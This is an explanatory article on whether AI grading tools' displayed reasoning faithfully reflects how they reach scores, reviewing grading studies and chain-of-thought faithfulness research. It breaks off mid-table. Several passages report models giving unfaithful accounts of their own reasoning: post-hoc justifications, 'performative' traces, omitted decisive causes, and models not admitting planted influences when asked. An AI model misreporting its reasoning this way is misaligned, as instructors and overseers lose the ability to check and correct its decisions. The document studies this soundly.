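# Displayed chain-of-thought reasoning as a check on AI grading: what the evidence on faithfulness shows

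## How an AI grader produces a score and the reasoning shown beside it

An AI grader is software that uses a large language model to suggest a score for a student's work. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage it receives. The instructor supplies the question and a rubric, which is the written marking scheme, and gets back a suggested score, often with written reasons for it. Most earlier programs for marking written answers had to learn from hundreds of answers that humans had already marked, and they generally produced only a number. With a language model, a teacher can describe the marking scheme in ordinary words, and the program that produces the score also produces text about it.

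Developers display this reasoning partly so that people can check the score. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, ask their grader for intermediate reasoning because, in their view, it makes the grading more transparent and can expose flaws in the rubric. Whether the reasoning can serve as a check depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects the computation that produced the score. Faithfulness depends in turn on how the reasoning is generated.

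### From rubric to score

Li and colleagues write the basic arrangement as a formula, ŷ = F_θ(G‖a). G is the rubric, a is the student's answer, and the bars mean that the software joins the two into a single text. F is the model, θ is the set of numbers inside it that were fixed by training, and ŷ is the suggested score. The joined text, or prompt, usually contains more than the rubric and the answer. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) used prompts that first tell the model to act as an expert in biology assessment. The prompts then describe the task, give instructions for one criterion (a separately scored line of the rubric), and end with up to ten answers that a human has already marked.

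The model handles all this as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it carries out a long chain of arithmetic and arrives at one number, z, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid C) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here C is all the text so far, v is a candidate for the next token, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of C, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A paragraph of reasoning takes about a hundred repetitions.

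The score comes out the same way. In "Score: 2/4" the "2" is one more token, and it appears because the arithmetic gave it a high probability after everything that preceded it. Unless a developer has built a separate step for the purpose, nothing in the system adds up points. Afterwards ordinary code searches the output for the grade and copies it into the box that the instructor sees. (Li and colleagues use regular expressions for this, a common tool for matching patterns in text.)

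Because of the randomness, the same answer can get different scores on different runs, so Gurin Schleifer and colleagues ran every prompt three times and kept the majority verdict. How the prompt is put together also matters. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Navaz and colleagues (2026) at first put three solutions to a problem into one prompt, but later stopped because they suspected that the quality of the first solution was affecting the marks for the other two. A claim about how well "GPT" or "Claude" grades is therefore always about a model with a particular prompt and particular software around it.

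### An invented example

Suppose a biology teacher asks why a plant cell does not burst in pure water. The case is invented, and so is the rubric, which gives one point for each of four criteria:

1. Water moves into the cell.
2. It does so because the cell contains more dissolved material than the water outside.
3. The cell wall resists the swelling.
4. Pressure inside the cell rises until, on balance, no more water enters.

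Under the rubric, markers should accept answers in a student's own words. One student writes, "Water goes in because there is more stuff dissolved inside the cell. It swells up but the stiff outer layer holds it in."

The AI grader suggests 2/4, with points for the first two criteria and none for the others. The reasoning beside the score reads, "The student correctly explains why water enters the cell but never mentions the cell wall or the build-up of pressure." The remark about pressure is fair, but the stiff outer layer the student mentions *is* the cell wall, so the answer deserves 3. An instructor who reads only the reasoning would still find a fairly convincing explanation for a 2.

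### Four kinds of text, and why their order matters

That sentence about the cell wall could have come from any of four places. Many current models write out long reasoning before they begin their answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Some companies replace the trace with a summary. A model can also give a rationale for its score in the answer itself, either before or after the score.

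| Text beside the score | What generates it, and when | Could it have influenced the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The grading model, before it starts its answer | Yes |
| Summary of the trace | A separate summarising step, from the trace | No, although the trace behind it could have |
| Rationale before the score | The grading model, inside its answer | Yes |
| Rationale after the score | The grading model, inside its answer | No |

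The last column follows from the formula above. When the model computes the token for the score, C contains only the prompt and the text the model has already generated. If the sentence about the cell wall came before the score, it was part of C and may have pushed the score towards 2. If it came after "2/4", it cannot have affected the score.

A rationale written after the score might still be accurate. The model generates it from the same rubric and student answer, and much of the computation behind the score remains available when it generates the later tokens. But "2/4" is now also part of C, and in written text a mark of 2/4 is usually followed by a justification of that mark. The rationale will therefore tend to fit the score whether the score is right or wrong.

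Developers who want the reasoning to influence the score therefore ask for it first. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealMath-Eval* with a prompt they call "Reason-then-Score". The model checks the student's steps against the rubric, identifies what is correct and incorrect, and only then assigns the total. This order allows the reasoning to influence the score but doesn't guarantee that it will, because a model can generate a paragraph of analysis and then give the same score it would have given without it.

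An instructor cannot tell from the screen whether the model generated the score or the comment first, because a product can print the comment above the score even if the model generated it second. If a reasoning trace already contains a verdict of 2/4, everything in the answer comes after that verdict, including a rationale placed before the official score.

### Who shows which

The reasoning an instructor sees depends first on the company that supplies the model, and three of the largest suppliers withhold the raw chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary, and on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the field is empty unless they do. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic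 states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the full reasoning leaves the company only in encrypted form. On several models, a developer who asks for the internal reasoning in the answer itself may be refused.

OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request, according to documentation that covers its GPT-6.2 Astra model. The hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so a summary of a few sentences may leave out nearly all of it. OpenAI's sample summary is written in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), and a reader could easily mistake it for the raw reasoning.

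Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series, similarly offers developers "thought summaries" but no raw thoughts. Google still recommends the summaries as a way to see how the model "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion", which assumes that the text reflects the computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception. Its *Thinking Mode* describes a field that returns the chain of thought with the answer. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can also see its chain of thought.

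The grading product then selects what to show the instructor. In Canvas, a widely used course management system, the instructor opens a submission and clicks a button, and a feature called IgniteAI Grading Assistance fills in a rating and a comment for every rubric criterion. Instructors can change either, and Instructure, the company behind Canvas, tells them to review and approve everything before they submit it. The comment is a rationale, and Instructure does not mention a reasoning trace in its guide. It also does not specify there whether the model generates the rating or the comment first, so an instructor cannot tell from the guide whether the comment could have influenced the rating.

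Instructure says more about other limits. The feature does not verify factual claims, has only limited defences against manipulation, and suits essays better than questions with a single correct answer. The plant-cell question, with its four fixed points, is arguably the wrong kind of question for it.

### How often the scores are wrong

Studies from 2026 found frequent errors in AI graders' scores, especially on partly correct answers, so instructors may need to read the reasons given for a score.

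The study by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues comes closest to the plant-cell case. They took 152 Israeli high-school students' answers to two questions on cellular respiration, one about smoking and one about anaemia. The rubric had ten yes-or-no criteria, and an expert's marks served as the standard. For each answer, the researchers counted the criteria on which another grader disagreed with the expert, so 0 means full agreement and 10 means none. They tested a second human expert, several general-purpose language models with a handful of marked examples in the prompt, and a smaller model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 669 students' marked responses.

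| Grader | Smoking question, average | Anaemia question, average | Range of averages for answers worth 4 to 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.11–0.50 |
| Fine-tuned smaller model | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86–1.50 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.66 | 1.42 | 2.25–2.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples | 0.91 | 3.86 | 1.22–4.25 |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever erred on answers that deserved full marks. On middling answers it got between two and three criteria out of ten wrong, while the second human got at most half a criterion wrong. Since two trained people agreed about these answers, the answers themselves do not seem to be the source of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 was erratic. It was the best of the general-purpose models on one question and by far the worst on the other, where it misjudged more than five criteria on answers that deserved no marks.

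These figures count individual criteria. If a grader wrongly gives one point and wrongly withholds another, the total is still right, and an instructor who checks only totals will miss both errors. The study used only two questions, and the researchers had developed their prompts for an older model, GPT-4o. Better prompts might narrow the gap.

Results in mathematics are similar. Mao and colleagues collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high schools and had four models score them against a step-by-step rubric. The best model matched the expert's mark exactly on 38% of answers. A second human re-marked 50 of the answers and matched the expert on 82% of them. Depending on the model, between 26% and 49% of scores were off by two points or more, while the second human was never off by that much. In these rubrics, an error that large usually means that the model missed or invented a substantive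 step.

The same models did better when the "students" were other language models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, matched the expert on 68% of machine-written solutions. This matters for reading the more favourable results. Donaldson and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro's marks on university physics problems correlated with human marks at 0.92, with an average error of 7.6 percentage points, but the solutions it was marking came from ChatGPT. When the same researchers wrote out solutions by hand and planted typical mistakes in some of them, most of the models marked the perfect scripts almost without error and did much worse on the flawed ones. In one flawed script the solution used 0.16 m where the question gave 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and awarded 4 out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. (The researchers concede that another human might have been kinder.)

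AI graders seem to do best when comparing pieces of work. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who run an assessment company that sells AI judging, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that when choosing the better of two pieces of children's writing, their AI judges agree with humans 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. This is a respectable result, even allowing for their commercial interest. But it tells a teacher little about how far to trust a score on a single criterion, because choosing the better of two essays differs from deciding whether one answer has earned its third point.

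AI graders tend to err towards generosity. A paper reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) found that AI tools typically award higher marks on average than people do. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's marks were badly off, and found that the most common error was giving partial credit for reasoning the student had not supplied. AI graders also make harsh errors, like the one in the plant-cell example, and Donaldson and colleagues saw more of these in newer models than in older ones.

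The models in these rubric studies date from early 2026 or before, and suppliers have since released better ones, so it is reasonable to expect some improvement. Donaldson and colleagues found that marking improved from one generation to the next, but Gurin Schleifer and colleagues saw no gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 when both had the same number of examples. Better general ability may not always mean better marking of half-right answers.

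### When the comment and the grade disagree

Teachers who have used these tools in class also report that the comment and the score do not always match. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried the Colleague AI platform with their own classes. Students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI scored 92% of submissions in the median classroom. Teachers could see the AI's feedback on each piece before returning their own feedback and grades.

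The teachers mostly preferred the comments to the scores. A marine biology teacher found the feedback fairly accurate but the scoring inconsistent, because the tool had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment worth 10. Another complaint was that the AI "took points off for things not in the rubric". An English teacher's students asked why some feedback was so positive when the score was low, and whether the grade was accurate. The teachers had to settle such cases, and Tian and colleagues concluded that this mediation was essential.

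The researchers did not count the mismatches, so the pilot cannot show how common they were. The teachers were volunteers using a single platform, and only 13 returned the survey. In that survey, 18% of responses (weighted by teacher) called the feedback incorrect or misleading. The pilot does show that an AI grader can produce a comment that doesn't match its score, which would be odd if the comment were simply a record of how the grader reached the score.

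Mismatches of this kind are easy to notice, because warm praise next to a low mark looks wrong and somebody asks about it. In the plant-cell example, the comment and the score agree with each other but conflict with the student's words "the stiff outer layer holds it". The instructor will find that conflict only by going back to the student's answer.

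## What it would mean to verify a grade by reading the reasoning

An instructor verifying the 2/4 in the plant-cell example may want to know whether 2/4 is the right grade. To find out, the instructor can compare the grade with the student's answer and the rubric. The comment's claim about the cell wall speeds this up, because the instructor can check it against the answer in a few seconds. The source of the claim doesn't matter for this check, since the claim would still be false if the model had generated it after the score or a colleague had written it in the margin.

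The instructor may also want to know whether the AI grader gave 2/4 for the reason in the comment, which cannot be determined from the student's answer. The grader may have withheld a point because it found no cell wall in the answer, or it may have given 2/4 because the answer was short and informal, then added the sentence about the cell wall as a justification. The comment could read the same in both cases. The instructor can therefore check the grade against the answer even if the comment is unfaithful, but needs a faithful comment to check how the grader reached that grade.

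### Checking the grade

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use "verification" only for determining whether an AI's answer is correct. They argue that explanations improve people's decisions only so far as they make this easier. Their model case is a maze. The AI's answer is that a route to the exit exists, and its explanation is a line drawn through the maze. Anyone can trace the line, and nobody needs to know how the AI found it. Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies of people working with AI advice. Explanations clearly helped people and AI to do better together than either did alone in only five, and in all five the explanation allowed people to check the answer. (Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, so the pattern is suggestive and no more.)

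Some comments on student work are as easy to check as the line through the maze. An instructor can check "Never mentions the cell wall" by reading a two-sentence answer. Checking "The argument is underdeveloped" requires reading the whole essay and forming a view, which is most of the work of grading. Quotations don't always help. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that an AI wrongly classed as positive, highlighting the complimentary phrases. Those phrases were in the review, but the correct classification depended on the parts that weren't highlighted.

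### Why the process matters

Instructors have reason to care how an AI grader reached its suggestions mainly because many answers have more than one defensible grade. Human markers sometimes disagreed even in the mathematics study by Mao and colleagues, and essays leave more room for disagreement. Suppose two essays of equal quality get a 4 and a 5, and either grade is defensible under the rubric. If the difference arose because one student writes in a non-standard dialect, the grading is unfair, but checking each grade separately will not reveal it.

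Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. A language model's responses can each look coherent while its behaviour shifts with something irrelevant, such as an opinion the user has expressed. They write the missing property as an invariance:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

In grading, x would be the essay, f the grader, and g a change that should not matter, such as a different name at the top. The equation compares two outputs, so a comment on one essay cannot show that it holds.

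A student who appeals a lost point usually needs a reason that refers to the rubric, and the instructor can supply one without knowing anything about the model. But a student who suspects that the grader penalised dialect is asking how it actually reached the grade, and a good justification of the grade doesn't answer that. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) consider what test takers, test developers and people who rely on test scores each need from explanations, and conclude that all of these needs depend on faithfulness. That seems too strong for ordinary appeals, but it is right for the complaint about dialect.

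Errors can also repeat across a class. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), simple AI graders often handle each answer separately, with no memory of earlier decisions, whereas human markers calibrate on sample answers and compare borderline cases. Suppose the plant-cell grader withholds a point whenever the words "cell wall" are missing, and 30 of 150 students describe the wall in their own words. An instructor who checks ten answers at random will find about two of these, and correcting them leaves about 28 wrong grades. If the grader's comments are faithful, the instructor can guess the fault from one case, rewrite that line of the rubric and regrade the whole class. But the new wording may change nothing if the comments are only justifications after the fact.

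### Plausibility, faithfulness, completeness and legibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers had often confused the two. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. (A clumsy one would at least have put the judge on guard.)

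Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking ones, but the highlights would not show how the system works.

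A comment can even resemble a human marker's when the scores differ. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven language models grade 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese, and measured how similar the models' rationales were to a certified rater's. GPT-3.5's rationales were less similar on average where the scores agreed (0.46) than where they differed by one point (0.54), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1 showed smaller differences in the same direction. The samples are tiny, and the measure may mostly pick up shared topics and vocabulary, though these also make a comment look right.

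Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4, and even confused reasoning can get a 4 if it is easy to follow. They also measure coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Completeness is more demanding. For Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a complete explanation discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion, though it need not match the internal computation step for step. A grading comment could have perfect coverage and still be incomplete if it set out a full case for a grade of 4 but didn't mention that the student's name had pulled the grade down from a 5.

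Emmons and colleagues found average scores above 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage in five reasoning models. Another language model did the scoring, using only hard problems that the models had solved correctly. The researchers left out easy tasks because the trace there may be a rationalisation unconnected to the computation. But instructors worry most about wrong grades, and a current model may well be able to mark a short biology answer without written reasoning.

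Each of these properties is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that the grader correctly gives the plant-cell answer 3/4, and that its comment correctly credits the movement of water, the dissolved material and the stiff outer layer. Suppose also that it gives 3/4 to nearly every two-sentence answer, and would have given this one the same grade if the second sentence had been about photosynthesis. The comment then describes the student's work accurately but doesn't explain how the grader reached the grade. Barez and colleagues cite a real case from arithmetic, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku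 adds 36 and 59. The model relies partly on stored patterns for numbers of roughly that size, but when a user asks for its method, its answer describes carrying digits, as taught in school. Accepting the 3/4 does not harm this student, but the grader would probably also give 3/4 to a student whose two sentences are worth 1.

A grade can also be right when the reason given for it misdescribes the student's work, which Fok and Weld call being "right for the wrong reason". If the comment credited a remark about pressure that the student never made, the instructor might reject a correct 3/4 along with the bad reason.

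In another case, every stated reason is true, but the decisive one is missing. Suppose the grader gives 2/4 because of the student's informal English, but the comment credits the first two criteria and notes that the answer doesn't mention pressure. With the plant-cell rubric, this leaves a visible gap, since the student lost two points and the comment accounts for one. An essay's score of 4 out of 6 for "development" leaves no such gap, because the same true remarks could accompany a 3 or a 5. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, regard such omissions as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, but either way the instructor doesn't learn about the penalty for informal English.

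The original 2/4 might come from faithful reasoning. Suppose the model generated the sentence about the cell wall before the score, and would have given 3/4 if that sentence had credited the stiff outer layer. The comment then reflects how the model reached the grade, leaves out nothing important and is easy to read. The grade is still wrong, because the model misread the answer. Barez and colleagues would probably not call this reasoning faithful, since their definition also requires the steps to be sound. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower definition requires only an accurate account of the model's reasoning. It suits grading better, because an instructor needs a faithful account of a mistake to correct it.

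### The argument in four premises

Anyone who offers displayed reasoning as a way to verify how an AI grader reached a grade relies on four premises, usually without spelling them out:

1. The grade depends on the reasoning.
2. The reasoning mentions what changed the grade.
3. The criteria and quotations in the reasoning did the work claimed for them.
4. The instructor notices when any of this fails.

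These can fail separately. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may influence an answer while omitting other influences. A trace as a whole may also affect the answer even if one quotation in it does not. To find statements that have no effect, Barez and colleagues propose replacing a statement with its opposite and seeing whether the answer stays the same. In the plant-cell case, that would mean changing "never mentions the cell wall" to "mentions the cell wall" and having the model generate the score again.

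| Premise | Does checking the grade require it? | Does checking how the grader reached it require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The grade depends on the reasoning | No | Yes |
| The reasoning mentions what changed the grade | No | Yes |
| The cited criteria and quotations did the work claimed | No, although accurate quotations save time | Yes |
| The instructor notices failures | Yes, where the grade or comment conflicts with the student's work or the rubric | Yes, including failures of the other three premises |

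The last row is hard to satisfy by reading alone. Anyone can catch a false claim about the student's answer by rereading the answer. But if the score never depended on the comment, or the comment left out something that affected the score, the text will often look the same as a faithful explanation. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that readers can judge only plausibility, more careful reading will not solve this. An instructor who wants to check the process needs evidence from outside the text, such as experiments on the same grader. Even an instructor checking only the grade has to resist being swayed by the reasoning, since Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that reasoning traces made people more willing to accept answers whether or not they were correct.

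### The case for displaying the reasoning

The strongest argument for displayed reasoning comes from educational measurement. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a tradition that treats a test score as the conclusion of an argument. The student's work supplies the data, a rule of reasoning turns the data into evidence, and the evidence supports a claim about what the student can do. On this view, a student or instructor can properly dispute a score only if they can see the argument behind it. Xiong and colleagues also write that explicit reasoning steps constrain a model to produce answers that follow from stated premises. If so, the reasoning helps determine the score, and reading it checks the grading process as well as the grade.

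Displayed reasoning can also help improve a rubric. Li and colleagues collect the answers on which their grader disagrees with an expert, use the grader's reasoning to revise the rubric, and then test whether the grades improve. This can work even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because they judge the revision by the expert's grades.

The argument weakens when it moves from checking what a justification says to claiming that the justification produced the score. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) describes a workflow in which GPT-5.2 scores each essay twice and justifies each score with quotations. Because the software keeps everything, a reviewer is supposed to be able to inspect "the reasoning that produced" the score. The records make it easy to check the quotations and compare the two runs, but they are not evidence that the justification produced the score. Xiong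 and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not match its answer.

Some developers accept this problem and design around it. *EssayCBM* (2025) objects that ordinary prompting leaves the link between rubric judgments and final grade implicit, and proposes a system in which the grade has to pass through explicit rubric-level scores. Kim and colleagues built a similar system for short answers, AnalyticScore. A language model labels whether each of up to 15 statements appears in the answer fully, partly or not at all, and a formula then adds up a weight for each label:

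$$\eta = \sum_i w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

Here r is the student's response, c_i is a statement, f is the label and w is its weight. The score depends on which two thresholds the total η falls between. An instructor who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the score. On ten questions, the system came within 0.06, on average, of the best uninterpretable method on a standard measure of agreement with human scores, where 1 is perfect. The model also generates a chain of thought when it assigns a label, but AnalyticScore discards it. The explanation faithfully shows how the labels produce the score, but not why the model chose each label.

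### The case against reading it as a record

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using the technique treated it as a way to interpret the model. Their main theoretical objection is that a language model computes along many routes at once but produces text one token at a time. For example, a model may work out 24 ÷ 3 by recalling a stored fact and calculating the division in parallel, but its written explanation will typically describe only one of these routes. They concede that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models. They support using chain of thought for communication, but not relying on it as an explanation without testing its causal role.

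Barez and colleagues also set out opposing views. A textbook explanation may help a doctor verify a diagnosis even when the model copied that diagnosis from similar cases. The same point applies to the plant-cell comment. On hard problems, the written steps may be part of the computation itself, so Barez and colleagues allow that faithfulness may need to be judged task by task.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that models often do better when they generate text before answering, but deny that readers can rely on the meaning of that text to explain the answer. Their clearest evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained models on mazes, the solutions, and the step-by-step records of a standard search algorithm. The trained models then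 generated their own records, whose validity was only loosely related to whether the solution was correct. Next they swapped the training records so that each maze came with another maze's record. The models still performed well, in some cases better than before, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct records with swapped ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that the intermediate text works like a helpful addition to the prompt. If T is the task and PA the added text, then

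$$P(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T+PA),T)) > P(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T),T))$$

where Sol means that the model's output solves the task. Nothing in the inequality requires PA to make sense to a human reader. The group also fine-tuned general-purpose models on question answering and found that incorrect traces in the training data worked even better than correct ones. These experiments establish that text can help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. They don't establish how often this happens when an ordinary model marks a student's work, since the researchers had deliberately trained their models on bad traces.

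They advise basing trust on a check of the solution itself, by the user or a separate verifier. Software can do this check for many problems in mathematics and programming. For the plant-cell question, the verifier is a person who knows some biology and reads the student's answer, which is the work instructors hoped the AI grader would save them.

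## Whether the grade depends on the reasoning

Experiments can test the first premise in a way that reading the reasoning cannot. The grade depends on the reasoning only if changing or removing the text would change the grade. A tester therefore changes or deletes some of the text that a model generated before its final answer, and checks whether that answer changes. If the plant-cell answer still gets 2/4 after the tester deletes the sentence about the cell wall, the grade did not depend on that sentence. A rationale generated after the score cannot have affected it, so the experiments only cover text generated before the score.

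### Four ways to interfere with a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use or adapt. The team gave a large language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model generated 100 chains of thought, averaging about four sentences each, and then had to name the most likely answer.

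The tests are easy to apply to an AI grader. Suppose the trace for the plant-cell answer has four sentences: the student says water enters the cell, gives the right reason, never mentions the cell wall, and never mentions pressure. The grader then gives a score of 2/4.

- To cut the trace short, the tester deletes everything after, say, the second sentence and makes the model give a score immediately. Repeating this after every sentence shows where the score settles.
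- To insert a mistake, the tester replaces one sentence with a false version and deletes the rest. The model then continues from the false sentence and gives a score.
- To paraphrase, the tester rewords the opening and has the model regenerate the remainder. If the score changes although the meaning hasn't, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader cannot see.
- To use filler, the tester replaces the whole trace with dots. Each extra token gives the model another round of arithmetic, so if dots improve the answers, the extra computation is helping and the words may not matter.

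Lanham and colleagues summarise the first two tests with an "area over the curve". If s(u) is the share of answers that stay the same when the model gets only a fraction u of its reasoning, then roughly

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - s(u)\bigr)\,du$$

A value of 0 means that no cut ever changes an answer, and higher values mean more dependence. For inserted mistakes, u is the fraction of the reasoning that comes before the mistake. Five of the eight tasks show the range:

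| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AOC, cutting short | AOC, inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil-service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
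| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the final answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but fewer than 10% of the school science questions. Most of the science explanations therefore accompanied answers the model would have given without them.

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. An AI grader's scores could likewise depend heavily on its reasoning without being more accurate as a result.

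Lanham and colleagues found that using filler dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy, and that rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit seemed to come from the meaning of the sentences. But they also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They suspect that a model relies on written steps when it cannot do the task without them.

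*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) explains that cutting or altering reasoning steps can detect that a model relies on its text. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the model may also use something else or leave relevant computation out of the text.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Cutting a trace short shows what a model would answer if it had to stop there. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also estimated the answer without interrupting the model. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. They compared the probe with the answers the model gave when forced to stop early, and with a second language model that read the trace so far and reported whether the trace had reached an answer.

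Boppana and colleagues used two large downloadable reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that usually need several steps. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. The trace continued to compare options after the outcome had become predictable, which the researchers call "performative" reasoning.

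Their measure of this is the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy change as the trace gets longer. A value near 0 means the two rise together, as they should if the model does its reasoning in the text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text was noticeably performative even on hard questions. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the generated text by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on the science problems, with similar accuracy.

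Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, though it was less clear whether the two happened at the same moment. An answer that a probe can predict may still be open to change, since the probe only reads the activations and doesn't interfere with the text.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the error, sometimes corrected the error openly, and sometimes followed the error to a wrong answer. The last outcome shows most clearly that the text was "load-bearing", meaning that the answer depended on it.

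With Gemma-2-9B, a small downloadable model, inserted errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The figures are not quite comparable, because the errors were altered numbers in the arithmetic problems and altered statements in the other two sets. Jia and Mu therefore tested each type of error on the other kind of task, and found that difficulty mattered far more than the type of error. Altered statements misled the model in only 6.5% of cases on school arithmetic, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% on a harder multi-step arithmetic task.

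Difficulty here depends on the model, and a harder question doesn't necessarily take more steps. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Both subjects presumably test mostly recall, so uncertainty about the answer may matter as much as the number of steps. That would be relevant to half-right student answers, which take few steps to mark but leave room for doubt.

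The result is limited to small models, and one that had been specially trained for reasoning followed far fewer of the planted errors. A repaired error is also little evidence of whether the text mattered, since the model may have processed the faulty sentence in order to correct it. Jia and Mu used another language model to separate silent recoveries from open corrections, and changing that model's instructions moved the share of silent recoveries from 4% to 89%. The change did not affect the count of wrong answers, on which their main finding rests.

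Jia and Mu see a dilemma in monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the reasoning has little effect on the answer, and on hard tasks the model follows an error before anyone can intervene. The second problem is less serious in grading, because the instructor reads the reasoning before approving a grade. If the grader misreads "stiff outer layer" and gives 2/4 as a result, the instructor can see the misreading that caused the wrong grade.

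### Asking the grader why it took off a mark

An instructor who doubts a grade may ask the AI grader to explain it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. They asked three downloadable reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, each with an item that nearly always appears. They then inserted a reason to omit that item at the start of the model's own reasoning trace. The reasons ranged from mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, to extreme, such as hatred of all humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models why the item was missing.

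| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, mild reason | Item listed, extreme reason | Admits mild reason | Admits extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
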